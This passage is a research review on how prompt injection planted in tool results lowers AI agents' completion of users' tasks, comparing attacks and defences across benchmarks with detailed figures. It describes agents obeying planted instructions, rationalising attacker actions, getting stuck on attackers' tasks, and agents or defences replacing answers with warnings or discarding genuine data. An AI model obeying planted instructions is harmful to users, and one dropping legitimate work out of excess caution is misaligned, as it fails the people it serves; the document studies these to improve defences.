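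The amount of work lost probably depends partly on whether the agent returns to the user's task after obeying the attacker, since an agent that never goes back can't finish what remains. Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful attacks and sorted them by whether the agent's final reply revealed the attacker's task. When it did, the agent had gone straight from the attacker's task to its final reply in 70.9% of cases. When it didn't, the agent had gone back to the user's task first in 67.7% of cases.

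ICoA partly tests this, since it directs the agent to go back to the user's task. With Llama 3.3 70B, ICoA and ChatInject both succeeded in about 32% of cases, but utility was 36.0% under ICoA and 24.7% under ChatInject. Going back to the task evidently doesn't guarantee finishing it, however, because with Qwen3-235B, ICoA succeeded in 55.4% of cases and utility fell by 54.6 points, the largest loss in the study.

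A count of double failures, where both the user's task and the attack fail, would show how much of the loss comes from successful attacks. None of the four newer studies reports one alongside its utility and attack success rates. Sehwag and colleagues record whether the user and the attacker succeeded in every case, but average the two results separately. They interpret large drops in utility as a sign that some agents stall even when the attack fails, which may be true, but the averages don't establish it. For Qwen3-235B, double failures could make up 31% to 58% of the attacked cases. The model fails 36% of cases without an attack, so double failures could be either rarer than these ordinary failures or much more common.

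### Work lost when the attack fails

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never obeyed the attacker in the 728 cases that Sehwag and colleagues ran with planted text in tool results, so both had perfect scores on the usual security measure. But GPT-5.5 completed about 36 fewer user tasks than it did without the attack, and GPT-5.4 about 28 fewer. Because no attack succeeded, none of this loss came from cases where the model obeyed the attacker and also failed the user's task.

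These losses are small, and chance could account for part of them. If all the cases were independent, the margin of error for GPT-5.5's loss of 4.9 points would be about 3.8 points. Sehwag and colleagues also tested the models with clean tool results and put the attacker's request in a follow-up message from the user, which gives a rough idea of the normal variation between runs. In this condition, no model's utility differed from its clean score by more than 1.9 points, and two models improved slightly. GPT-5.5 gained 0.6 points, which makes its loss under the ordinary attack look real. GPT-5.4 fell by 1.8 points, nearly half as much as it lost under the ordinary attack, so the evidence for that model is weaker.

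Their tests of agents that first had to ask the user a question found similar losses. When the planted text then arrived in a tool result, GPT-5.4 lost 2.8 points with no successful attacks, and GPT-5.5 lost 3.8 points with attacks succeeding in 0.2% of cases. A loss of roughly three to five points is a reasonable estimate only for these models, which resist injection well, and only on these tasks.

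GPT-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, lost far more. The plain order succeeded against it in one of 389 cases, yet its utility fell from 66.7% to 19.6%. Neither the weighting nor the small number of clean tasks could plausibly explain a fall of 47 points. Chang and colleagues treat GPT-oss as an exception among their six models, and report that its runs ended early after it was sidetracked into repeated tool calls.

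The GPT-oss results also show that utility is a poor indicator of whether an attack succeeded. ChatInject raised the attack success rate from 0.3% to 51.4%, but utility barely changed, from 19.6% to 18.8%. The share of cases in which both the user's task and the attack failed fell from about 80% under the plain order to somewhere between 30% and 49% under ChatInject.

GLM-4.5 and Llama-4 also lost utility when almost no attacks succeeded, by 7.6 and 6.3 points. But each loss equals only about four of the 57 clean tasks, so a few lucky clean runs or the difference in weighting could explain much of it.

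Chang and colleagues found further evidence that attacks can do more damage to the user's task without succeeding more often. They planted invented conversations with different numbers of turns. Utility fell steadily as the conversations got longer, while the attack success rate stayed roughly the same.

The results for GPT-5.1 on AgentDyn are suggestive but harder to interpret. Li and colleagues tried four attacks, one of them tailored to AgentDyn's scenarios, and none succeeded in more than 5.6% of cases. Utility was 7 to 12 points lower under each attack, and 7.3 points lower under the least successful one, which worked in only 0.5% of cases. But the four comparisons aren't independent, because each uses the same clean score from 60 tasks. If GPT-5.1 did unusually well on the clean tasks by chance, all four losses are overstated.

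### Agents that lose little or nothing

Some models kept nearly all their utility under attack. On AgentDyn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7% without an attack and between 68.2% and 70.7% under the same four attacks. GPT-5-mini scored 65.0% without an attack and between 62.3% and 64.8% with one. Attacks rarely succeeded against either model, so an agent can resist injections without losing much utility.

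GPT-4o obeyed the attacker in 37.8% of AgentDyn cases, yet its utility rose by 2.2 points under attack. Gemini-2.5 Pro's utility rose by 5.3 points, with an attack success rate of 20.6%. These increases are too small to show that the attacks helped. There were only 60 clean tasks, so each one counts for 1.7 points. GPT-4o's increase is therefore little more than one task, and Gemini's is about three. GPT-4o improved only on the software tasks and did slightly worse on the rest.

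The fact that GPT-4o showed no loss on AgentDyn is more informative than its small gain, because it lost 19 points to the same kind of attack in AgentDojo. Either it often completed both the user's task and the attacker's on AgentDyn, or it mostly obeyed the attacker on tasks it would have failed anyway. The two rates are consistent with both explanations.

An average can also hide a loss in one environment. In AgentDyn's daily-chores environment, GPT-5-mini's utility fell from 80.0% without attacks to 71.5% under attack, although none of the 200 attacks succeeded. Its utility rose 3.9 points in each of the other two environments, so its overall score hardly changed. The drop could be due to chance, since it amounts to fewer than two of the 20 clean tasks.

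AgentDyn's setup may also make agents look less disrupted than they would be in practice. Li and colleagues found that agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, which lowered utility, so they told the agents to complete every task without asking. Without that instruction, an agent that became suspicious of planted text might stop and ask the user what to do. The instruction could suppress such questions both with and without an attack, and the published scores don't show how much difference it made.

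Chang and colleagues report that three closed models (GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini-2.5 Pro) kept more of the user's work than the open models did. GPT-4o's utility rose from 69.7% to 76.1% under one variant of ChatInject. But the baseline for these comparisons is utility under a simpler attack, a plain injected instruction. The comparisons therefore show how much a more elaborate attack increased or reduced the damage, but not how much work the closed models lost overall.

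### Do capable models have more to lose?

An agent that completes 23% of its tasks without an attack can lose at most 23 percentage points under attack, while one that completes 90% can lose up to 90. Chang and colleagues use this limit to explain why Llama-4's utility fell relatively little. However, a model's completion rate without an attack doesn't predict well how much it will lose.

Among the ten models that Sehwag and colleagues tested, the more capable ones didn't generally lose more utility under attack (the correlation between clean utility and utility loss is about −0.2). Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest clean utility, 97.8%, and lost 4.1 points, while DeepSeek V3.2 started at 80.1% and lost 51.9 points. The difference in their losses is much easier to explain by how often they obeyed the attacker (2.1% and 65.4%) than by their clean utility.

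Weak models often fail even without an attack, which explains some small losses, but only when the loss is measured in percentage points. Dividing the loss by the agent's score without an attack gives the share of its normal work that it lost. In tests by Chang and colleagues, Llama-4 and GLM-4.5 lost similar numbers of percentage points under the plain order, but this was 28% of Llama-4's normal work and only 9% of GLM-4.5's.

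The contrast is greater on AgentDyn. Llama 3.3 70B lost only 3.9 points, but that was 38% of the work it could normally do. Qwen3-235B fell from 23.3% to 10.7%, losing more than half. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 1%. These shares are uncertain for the weakest models because completing 10% of 60 tasks means completing only six. Still, they suggest that a small loss in points can be serious for someone who relies on the few tasks a weak agent can do.

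An agent that completes few tasks can still be hard to disrupt. In tests by Sehwag and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 completed only 44.0% of tasks without an attack, fewer than any other model, but its completion rate fell by just 1.6 percentage points under attack, a loss of less than 4% of its normal work. The ability to complete tasks is partly separate from the ability to continue them when hostile text appears.

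How often a model obeys the attacker doesn't fully explain the differences either. On AgentDyn, the correlation between attack success and utility loss is only about 0.2 across eleven models. These exclude Kimi-K2.5, whose clean scores are identical to Claude Sonnet 4.5's in every environment, probably because of a copying error. GPT-oss lost most of its utility while almost never obeying the plain order. A buyer therefore needs to test an agent under attack to learn how much work it will lose, because neither its clean score nor its attack success rate is enough to predict the loss.

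### Long tasks and agents that use a browser

Long tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and hostile text reduces this to 97%. On a task with three steps, its chance of success falls by about 3 points, from 94% to 91%. On a task with twenty steps, it falls by about 12 points, from 67% to 54%. This assumes that the text affects every step, which is possible because the text usually stays in the agent's prompt. But the effect could also be limited to the step where the agent first reads it.

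Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utility under attack fell from 100% on tasks with two steps to 23.6% on tasks with more than ten. They don't report scores without attacks by task length, so the fall could simply be because longer tasks are harder.

A rough comparison of AgentDyn's three environments shows that task length alone is a poor guide to how much work is lost under attack. Shopping tasks take 9.3 steps on average, while software tasks and daily chores each take about 6.3. Yet across the same eleven models, scores under attack were lower than clean scores by an average of about 1 point in shopping, 2 in software tasks and 9 in daily chores. For most of the models, attacks also succeeded most often in daily chores, which may explain the larger loss there. Length may still have an effect, since the environments also differ in other ways.

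Longer tasks might even make attacks less likely to succeed. ICoA succeeded against Qwen3-235B in 32.5% of AgentDojo's office cases, compared with 82% to 96% in the other environments. Lee and colleagues suggest that the office tasks are longer and involve more tools, giving the agent more opportunities to skip the planted instruction. As tasks get longer, however, the agent could become more likely to fail the user for other reasons.

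This uncertainty matters most for browser agents, which navigate websites, and computer-use agents, which operate a whole desktop. Both may need dozens of clicks for one job, and both can fail by missing a button or misreading a page. Lee and colleagues note that researchers increasingly study injections against agents that use graphical interfaces. But the results in the table come from agents that call tools and receive text, so browser and computer-use agents may lose a different amount of work.

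AgentDyn comes closest to web browsing. It presents websites as realistic page code, includes forms to fill in, and plants text on web pages only where an outsider could plausibly reach, such as in an advertising banner. But its agents still work through tool calls, so they avoid many of the mistakes that come with reading a screen and clicking on it.

The security scores in *Harness Matters* and *MobileWorldSafety* don't provide the missing figure for web and mobile agents either, because both leave out runs in which the agent lacked the necessary skill.

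## How does injected text spoil a task without taking over the agent?

An agent can avoid doing what the attacker wants and still fail the user in at least five ways. In each invented example below, the user asks the agent to summarize one day's appointments. The agent reads a calendar in which a stranger has planted an instruction to email him a security code, but it never sends the code.

| What goes wrong | What the agent does after reading the calendar | What the user receives |
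|---|---|---|
| It gets stuck on the attacker's task | Searches the inbox for the code, finds nothing, searches the cloud drive, finds nothing, and stops | A message that it couldn't find the code |
| A warning replaces the answer | Identifies the planted instruction and makes no more tool calls | A warning about a suspicious calendar entry |
| It discards genuine data | Treats the whole calendar as unreliable because of one entry | A reply that it has no trustworthy information about that day |
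| It absorbs a false fact or an extra requirement | Ignores the request for the code, but believes a line in the same entry that cancels the afternoon's meetings | A summary of the morning only |
| The planted text crowds out what it needs | Reads a very long planted entry, then writes the summary | A summary that omits two appointments |

A good benchmark would fail all five replies, but the score alone wouldn't show which problem had occurred. To find out, someone has to read the trace, which records the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results.

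### Getting stuck on the attacker's task

Lee and colleagues found that an agent's final reply tends to describe whatever it did last, which is the attacker's task unless the agent has gone back to the user's. An agent that has spent its last few steps looking for a security code will therefore probably write about the code, even if it never found one. Applying the finding to failed attacks like this is an inference, because they analysed only traces from successful attacks.

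Whether the agent returns to the user's task after obeying injected text seems to depend heavily on what that text says. Gemini-2.5-Flash obeyed a bare to-do item in 26 of 949 cases and returned to the user's task in only 6 (23%). When Lee and colleagues added sentences telling it to resume the user's task, it obeyed in 240 cases and returned in 180 (75%). The added sentences also made the model obey far more often, so the two percentages cover different sets of cases.

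Agents can also start an injection task without finishing it, as GPT-4o often did with the two-part travel injection that Debenedetti and colleagues used. This doesn't show that the user's own booking failed in those runs.

The ChatInject study provides the closest evidence from attacks that failed completely. GPT-oss's runs ended early after repeated tool calls, even though the plain injected order almost never succeeded.

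### Warnings in place of answers

An agent that becomes suspicious doesn't necessarily stop. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, ran four attacks against Qwen-2.5-14B on AgentDojo's banking tasks, 576 cases in all, and the model obeyed the attacker in 97.4% of them. They then searched the model's written reasoning for telltale words and sorted the hijacked runs into four categories:

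- Immediate: the agent obeyed without any visible deliberation.
- Hedging: it expressed uncertainty, then obeyed.
- Rationalised: it presented the attacker's action as part of the user's task.
- Reluctant: it objected, for example by calling the instruction suspicious, and obeyed anyway.

About 66% of the hijacked runs showed no hesitation, 10.9% contained a rationalisation, and 6.2% contained an objection. The objections show that an agent can identify an injection without resisting it. These categories cover only hijacked runs, so they leave out agents that object, stop and warn the user. A search for particular words will also miss doubts that the model expresses differently or doesn't write down. Zhu and colleagues found that the model's word choices were less certain in hijacked runs than in undisturbed ones, even though its reasoning seldom mentioned doubt.

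Their utility figures don't help connect these categories with lost work. They define utility as the share of runs in which the agent completes the user's task, whether or not the attacker succeeds. But there are 16 user tasks, and all nine models' scores are exact multiples of 1/16 (Qwen-2.5-14B's is 62.5%, or 10/16). The scores may therefore come from a single run of each task without an attack, in which case they don't measure the effect of the attacks.

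To learn how often a warning replaces an answer, a tester would need to apply similar categories to the runs in which the attack failed. The tester should also separate warnings that accompany a complete answer from warnings that replace one, because only the second kind leaves the user without her summary. Some attackers write text specifically to provoke a refusal, which would make warnings without answers more common than with ordinary injections.

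### Throwing out the genuine data

Distrusting a whole document is safe only if the agent doesn't need anything else in it. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the agent always needs something else. They took 89 tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line and moved a necessary piece of information from each request into a file or other material that the agent would normally come across. Next to it they put a harmless but irrelevant instruction, such as one to create an extra file. An agent that ignores both the information and the instruction will fail the user's task, and one that follows both will finish it but do unnecessary work.

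The researchers sorted traces into five categories. "Aligned" agents used the necessary information and rejected the irrelevant instruction, while "compliant" agents acted on both. Others acted only on the irrelevant instruction ("distractor only"), acted on neither ("ignored"), or never came across the text ("not observed"). A language model assigned the labels, which agreed with a direct check of the files in 95.3% of cases.

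Mavali and colleagues conclude that agents more often did too much than lost track of the user's task. A substantial share of runs were compliant, and discarding everything wasn't the main problem. Counting only tasks it could solve with the full instructions, GPT-5.5 solved the task in 85% of the runs where it saw the necessary information, but it also carried out the irrelevant instruction 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 77% on the same measure and carried out the irrelevant instruction only 6% of the time.

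Across all ten models, the correlation between using the necessary information and resisting the irrelevant instruction was slightly positive, at about 0.15. So the models that resisted best weren't generally doing it by ignoring everything. But when Mavali and colleagues added defences against prompt injection, the defences often stopped agents from using the necessary information as well. When agents do ignore everything, the cause may therefore be added defences more than the models' own caution.

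The "ignored" category isn't enough to settle this, because an agent may overlook a useful line without distrusting it. An agent's results also vary from run to run, so not every failure after seeing the information involves the planted text.

### Absorbing a false fact or an extra requirement

Planted text can change an agent's answer without causing any unauthorised tool calls. In an example from Debenedetti and colleagues, a user asks for a hotel recommendation, and the agent reads a listing with text designed to make it always choose that hotel. The agent uses only the tools it needs for the user's request, so restricting it to those tools wouldn't help. If the hotel's owner planted the text and the agent recommends the hotel, the attack has succeeded. But an attack can also spoil the task when it fails. An attacker who wanted a security code may not get it, while the agent picks up a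 false claim from the surrounding text and gives the user a wrong answer.

Extra requirements can come from text that nobody intended as an attack. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks such as translating or polishing a document that contained three leftover notes, for example an editor's comment or a formatting suggestion. The models were supposed to treat the notes as part of the document, and they passed only if they did the task correctly, kept the right format and followed none of the notes.

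Without step-by-step reasoning, the pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 66.0% for the smallest model to 37.6% for the largest. Su and colleagues suggest that larger models over-interpret the document, treating stray remarks as instructions about how to handle the rest of it. Step-by-step reasoning made the small and medium-sized conventional models worse, but improved the three models that activate only part of their network for each word.

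The strict scoring makes these failures look more frequent than they are for any one note. If the largest model always did the job properly and its three chances to fail were independent, resisting each note 72% of the time would be enough to pass 37.6% of the tests. Each test also involved only a single response, and an agent that takes several steps might have more chances either to follow a note or to correct its mistake.

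*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small experiment that shows how selective this effect can be. Howard gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five visible problems and an optional challenge. One version of the file also contained a sixth problem that software could extract but a reader couldn't see. Both assistants solved the hidden problem correctly, and neither added a sixth problem when given the ordinary version.

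Neither assistant complied with the hidden request for a cryptographic signature or visibly answered the one about which model it was. Both noted that the sixth problem wasn't on the printed page and still answered all the visible ones, so an agent can flag suspicious text without withholding the user's answer. Each assistant was run only once on each version, so the experiment shows only that this can happen.

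Whether an extra answer counts as a failure depends on what the user does with it. A teacher can cross out a sixth solution, but a program might reject an entire file because of an unexpected column. Tests that check only for the required content will miss that kind of damage.

### Crowding out, and text with no instruction

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around an agent often has to drop or shorten older material during a long task. A long planted entry uses up some of that space, and the software may then remove details the agent still needs. Text can also do harm well before the agent reaches the limit, even if it contains no instructions.

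Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems and found that models' accuracy fell sharply. Telling the models to ignore it made the drop smaller. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, controlled the distracting material more precisely and found that it affected both the steps models chose and the accuracy of their arithmetic. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also go wrong when the prompt contains distracting text.

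*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) investigates how this happens inside a model. In one example, a model completes a sentence about the capital of Germany after reading one added statement. The table shows how each statement changed the model's raw score for "Berlin". The last column converts this into the change in Berlin's odds against another answer whose score stayed the same.

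| Added text | Change in Berlin's score | Berlin's odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that Berlin is the capital | +4.8 | 122 |
| A statement that Paris is the capital of France | +1.8 | 6 |
| The single word "Calculator" | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| A three-word sentence about computers | −1.1 | 0.33 |
| A five-word sentence about computers | −2.3 | 0.10 |
| A false statement that Munich is the capital | −2.6 | 0.07 |

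In this one example, an irrelevant sentence lowered the score for the right answer almost as much as a false one, though neither contained an instruction. The false sentence probably also raised the score for "Munich", which would make it more harmful than the table shows.

Injected text can spoil a task by drawing attention away from the question. A model's attention heads carry information from earlier words to the point where it predicts the next one, and each head divides a fixed amount of attention among those words. If a head gives 30% of its attention to an irrelevant sentence, only 70% remains for everything else, including the question. All else being equal, the question's contribution falls by 30%, and blocking the head from reading the irrelevant sentence would then raise that contribution by about 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43).

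Kukreja and colleagues found that adding irrelevant text left the models' information about the subject largely intact. The right answer lost support mainly because the question contributed less to the prediction, while words related to the irrelevant text gained support.

Tests of this explanation used four sets of questions, two in arithmetic and two in reading comprehension. Preventing about ten attention heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the surrounding text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. Replacing the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with the state from a clean run recovered 97.6%. The second method requires a clean run to copy from, but its result suggests that nearly all the damage was reversible at the end of the prompt.

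These results may not apply directly to agents. Kukreja and colleagues used fairly small models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, while agents normally use models that have. Instruction-trained models may be better at ignoring irrelevant statements. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that irrelevant text slightly reduced support for the right answer in several models, but not in the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. Su and colleagues' results suggest that instruction-trained models may also be worse at ignoring stray requests.

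The losses can also be modest. *NanoKnow* (2026) gave a small model 200-word passages that didn't contain the answer to its question. Accuracy was 3.2 percentage points lower than with no passage on one set of questions and 1.5 points lower on another.

### How much of the loss needs an instruction?

The agent results suggest that short pieces of extra text do little damage by themselves. The four models that Lee and colleagues tested lost between 2.2 and 6.8 points of utility under the bare to-do item. That loss includes the effects of the extra words, the instruction, and the 3% to 4% of cases in which the agent obeyed. The same models lost between 11.7 and 34.5 points under AgentDojo's main attack, which presents the same requests as an urgent message from the user.

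The main attack's extra length could explain part of the difference, but a few more sentences seem unlikely to lower an agent's performance by 30 points just by taking up space. In *NanoKnow*, 200 irrelevant words lowered a much smaller model's performance by about 3 points. Most of the larger losses probably require an instruction, although not necessarily one that the agent carries out, since GPT-oss lost 47 points to a short instruction that it almost never completed.

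Injected text could spoil tasks differently in models that resist injection well. GPT-5.5 lost about 5 points in tests where no attack succeeded, and irrelevant text alone could cause a loss that small. If so, training the model to reject instructions more reliably would not reduce the loss.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A tester could distinguish these effects by running the same tasks with four versions of the calendar. One would have no added text. The other three would have neutral text, a harmless instruction or a malicious instruction, all the same length and in the same place. The results below are invented.

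| Text added to the calendar | User tasks completed | Further loss | What the further loss measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | | |
| Neutral text | 77% | 3 points | The effect of having more to read |
| Harmless instruction | 70% | 7 points | The effect of text that asks for an action |
| Malicious instruction | 55% | 15 points | The effect of the request being hostile |

The two instructions should require the same tools and about the same number of steps. For example, the harmless one might tell the agent to email the agenda to a colleague, and the malicious one might tell it to email a security code to a stranger. If the malicious instruction includes an urgent appeal, the harmless one should too. Otherwise, the last comparison would measure the effect of persuasive wording as well as the effect of hostility.

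Crowding out should appear with the neutral text, extra requirements with the harmless instruction, and warnings and distrust mainly with the malicious one. An agent could get stuck on either instruction, so the tester would still have to read the traces. The tester would also need to count hijacked runs separately. Measuring the effect of false facts would require a fifth version, with a false statement about the appointments but no request.

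The smaller effects would take many runs to detect. A tester would need about 2,900 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing completion rates of 80% and 77% at the usual significance level, but only about 160 for rates of 70% and 55%. Comparing the two versions task by task would reduce these numbers if the tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. Debenedetti and colleagues compared clean tasks with malicious instructions, and Kukreja and colleagues compared clean questions with irrelevant text. Howard's quiz compared a clean document with one containing mostly harmless instructions, but it ran the comparison only once for each assistant. Mavali and colleagues used harmless instructions on a much larger scale, and GPT-5.5's completion rate fell from 73% on the original tasks to 62% on the altered ones. But the researchers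 had also moved necessary information out of the user's request, and the agent saw the text containing that information in only 88% of runs, so the irrelevant instruction may have caused little of the fall. Because these studies used different tasks and models, subtracting one result from another wouldn't show how much each cause contributes.

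## Do defences protect the task or add to the loss?

An agent that stops at the first hint of an injection has an attack success rate of zero, but it also never finishes a task that someone has attacked. Few real defences go this far, though many gain security partly by giving up work the user wanted. With a few defences, the agent finishes more of the user's work under attack than it would undefended. Much depends on what the defence does with the genuine information next to the planted text.

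### How better detection can reduce finished work

Suppose a detector scans every tool result and ends the run whenever it finds an injection. If it catches 90% of injections, the agent can complete at most 10% of attacked tasks, and it won't complete all of those either:

Utility under attack = share of injections missed × utility when an injection gets through

With no defence, GPT-4o completed about 50% of AgentDojo's attacked tasks and obeyed the attacker in about 48% of cases. The 90% detector would reduce both figures to about 5%, and a 99% detector to about 0.5%. In every 100 attacked cases, the 99% detector would prevent about four more successful attacks than the 90% detector, but the agent would also finish four or five fewer tasks. This assumes that the agent has to read the planted text before it can finish, which AgentDojo's design is meant to ensure.

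### What happens to the rest of the document

In the calendar example, the appointments and the attacker's instruction arrive in the same tool result. The table shows how each kind of defence handles them.

| Defence | What it does | What happens to the genuine appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that aborts | Ends the run when it flags a tool result | Lost, along with the rest of the task |
| Detector that discards | Withholds the flagged result and lets the agent continue | Lost, unless the agent can find them elsewhere |
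| Re-execution check | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for actions that appear in both runs | Readable, but the agent may be unable to act on them |
| Isolated planning | Plans from the user's request alone and gives the calendar to a model with no tools | Kept, if the plan was right from the start |
| Tool limits | Takes away tools that the task doesn't seem to need | Kept, along with the planted text |
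| Targeted removal | Deletes the planted text and passes on the rest | Kept, if the deletion is accurate |
| Prompting | Marks tool results as untrusted, or repeats the user's request after each one | Kept, along with the planted text |
| Training | Changes the model so that it ignores planted instructions | Kept, if the model ignores nothing else |

A detector that discards results does less damage if it scans them in small pieces. If it checks each calendar entry separately, it might discard only the poisoned one. This is harder with a letter or a web page, which has no obvious divisions.

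MELON, the best-known re-execution check, runs the agent again with the user's request masked. Legitimate actions normally depend on that request, so if the agent still tries to email the security code, the instruction must have come from the calendar, and MELON treats the email as an attack. But legitimate actions can also depend on tool results. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that MELON can block such actions, and that CaMeL, which isolates planning, has a similar problem.

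CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first writes a plan as a short program, using only the user's request. The second reads the calendar but has no tools, so planted text can't make it send anything. This works well for summarising one day's appointments, but badly when the user asks the agent to do whatever her manager's latest email requires, because the first model can't plan those steps without reading the email.

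AgentDojo's tool filter makes the model choose its tools before it reads any outside text. For the calendar request, it would keep the tool that reads appointments and drop the one that sends email. The code would be safe, but the agent would still read the planted instruction and could waste the run looking for the code. The filter also fails if the user's task requires the same tools as the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues found this overlap in 17% of their test cases.

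Targeted removal seems the most direct way to save the user's task. PromptArmor uses a language model to find the planted instruction and delete it. Li and colleagues expect this to preserve more of an agent's usefulness than discarding the whole result, but they didn't include it among the ten defences they tested. Deletion can also leave part of the injection in place or remove a line the user needed, such as a genuine request to bring a contract to the meeting.

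### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues tested four defences on GPT-4o in 2024, and three of them helped the agent finish more work under attack. Utility under attack was 50.0% with no defence, 55.6% with special marks around tool results, 56.3% with the tool filter, and 67.3% when the software repeated the user's request after each tool call. Repeating the request also raised utility without an attack from 69.0% to 85.5%, perhaps because it kept the agent's attention on the original job. But attacks still succeeded in 27.8% of cases with this defence, and the researchers doubted that it would work against an attacker who knew about it.

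The fourth defence was a detector that aborted the run when it flagged an attack. It cut attack success to about 8%, but it also cut utility under attack to 21.1%. Much of that loss came from false alarms. With each of the four defences, utility was roughly 15 to 20 points lower under attack than without one, so the detector's utility without attacks was probably between 36% and 41%. False alarms would then have prevented over 40% of the work GPT-4o could otherwise do.

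The detector must also have missed the injection in nearly all the attacked tasks that the agent finished, since a correct detection would have ended the run. Catching more injections would have pushed the figure below 21.1%.

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tested the same four defences against attacks seeking a bank customer's personal data. On AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, the detector and the repeated request stopped every attack, and the tool filter let 3.1% through. Every defence except the detector lowered GPT-4o's utility, with and without attacks. That conflicts with the 2024 finding that some defences improve utility without attacks, but with only 16 tasks without attacks, each one accounts for more than 6 percentage points of the utility score.

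The results changed when Alizadeh and colleagues added 32 synthetic banking tasks to the original 16. Across all 48 tasks, every defence lowered utility, with and without attacks, and none stopped every attack. The detector stopped nearly all of them but lowered utility a lot. Repeating the request reduced utility less than it had on the original 16 tasks, but gave much weaker protection. A buyer choosing between these two defences based on the original tasks could easily have chosen wrongly.

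A larger comparison by He and colleagues used five attacks, with 420 cases for each. The table gives the averages for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. PromptGuard, PIGuard and DataSentinel are detectors that discard the results they flag. Spotlighting marks tool results as untrusted, and sandwiching repeats the user's request. The last column gives the possible range of double failures, calculated from the two rates under attack.

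| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success | Double failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 44.5% | 33.3% | 22–56% |
| Spotlighting | 57.7% | 43.3% | 29.1% | 28–57% |
| Sandwiching | 60.8% | 49.1% | 17.1% | 34–51% |
| PromptGuard | 63.9% | 25.5% | 10.3% | 64–74% |
| PIGuard | 63.9% | 33.8% | 3.3% | 63–66% |
| DataSentinel | 57.7% | 36.1% | 23.4% | 41–64% |
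| MELON | 54.6% | 37.7% | 3.9% | 58–62% |
| CaMeL | 57.7% | 37.1% | 1.7% | 61–63% |
| PIPETTE | 65.0% | 57.9% | 0.5% | 42% |

PromptGuard, PIGuard, MELON and CaMeL all produced more double failures, in which neither the user nor the attacker succeeded, than the maximum possible for the undefended agent. They prevented most of the hijackings, but in many cases where only the attacker would have succeeded, the user's task still failed. The defended agents also failed some tasks that the undefended agent would have finished.

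A test without attacks would have missed the loss of work caused by PromptGuard and PIGuard. Agents using either detector completed two more of the 97 clean tasks than the undefended agent, because the detectors rarely interfered. Under attack, agents finished 19 percentage points less work with PromptGuard than the undefended agent did, and 11 points less with PIGuard.

PIPETTE, a training method, has the highest utility with and without attacks and the lowest attack success. But He and colleagues developed it themselves, so their results for both PIPETTE and its rivals deserve some caution, although another team found the same weakness in PromptGuard. They also trained the model on AgentDyn, which shares its email, calendar, banking and file tools with AgentDojo, so the model had already seen part of the test environment, though not the test tasks.

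### Results on open-ended tasks

Li and colleagues count only 6 tasks, out of AgentDojo's 97, that require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. AgentDojo also contains few legitimate instructions from third parties. A defence can therefore score well by holding the agent to its first plan and treating every third-party instruction as hostile. AgentDyn's open-ended tasks remove both shortcuts.

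The table shows the results for GPT-4o. The last column shows how many fewer tasks the agent finishes for each successful attack prevented. It is the fall in utility under attack divided by the fall in attack success, both measured against no defence.

| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success | Tasks lost per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% | |
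| Sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% | None |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% | 0.3 |
| ProtectAI (detector) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.5 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.5 |
| PromptGuard2 (detector) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% | 3.3 |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 1.5 |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5 |
| Progent (changing tool limits) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% | 1.4 |
| DRIFT (plan with later checks) | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% | 0.8 |

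CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, even without an attack, because it fixed its plan before the agent learned what to do. The tool filter failed for a related reason, removing tools that looked unnecessary at the start but turned out to be essential. Progent can adjust an agent's permissions during a run, but its mistakes with AgentDyn's larger set of tools accumulated until it blocked nearly everything useful.

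These results are extreme because the test consists entirely of tasks that CaMeL can't plan. AgentDojo is extreme in the other direction, since only about one in sixteen of its tasks needs a new plan. To predict how much legitimate work CaMeL would disrupt, an operator therefore needs to know how many of the agent's real jobs depend on what it finds while working.

The ProtectAI detector and PIGuard failed because they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones. AgentDyn shares three authors with PIGuard, and they had no reason to exaggerate PIGuard's failure, which makes that result more credible. The same three worked on DRIFT. Agents completed far more work with DRIFT than with any of the other three defences that restrict an agent's plans or tools, so that result needs an independent check.

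PromptGuard2 repeated the pattern from He and colleagues' test. It did no visible harm without an attack, but under attack it discarded whole tool results, and the agent's utility fell to 20.8% while more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rarely obeyed the attacker even without the defence, it lowered attack success by 3.7 points and utility under attack by 27.7 points, or 7.5 finished tasks lost for each attack prevented.

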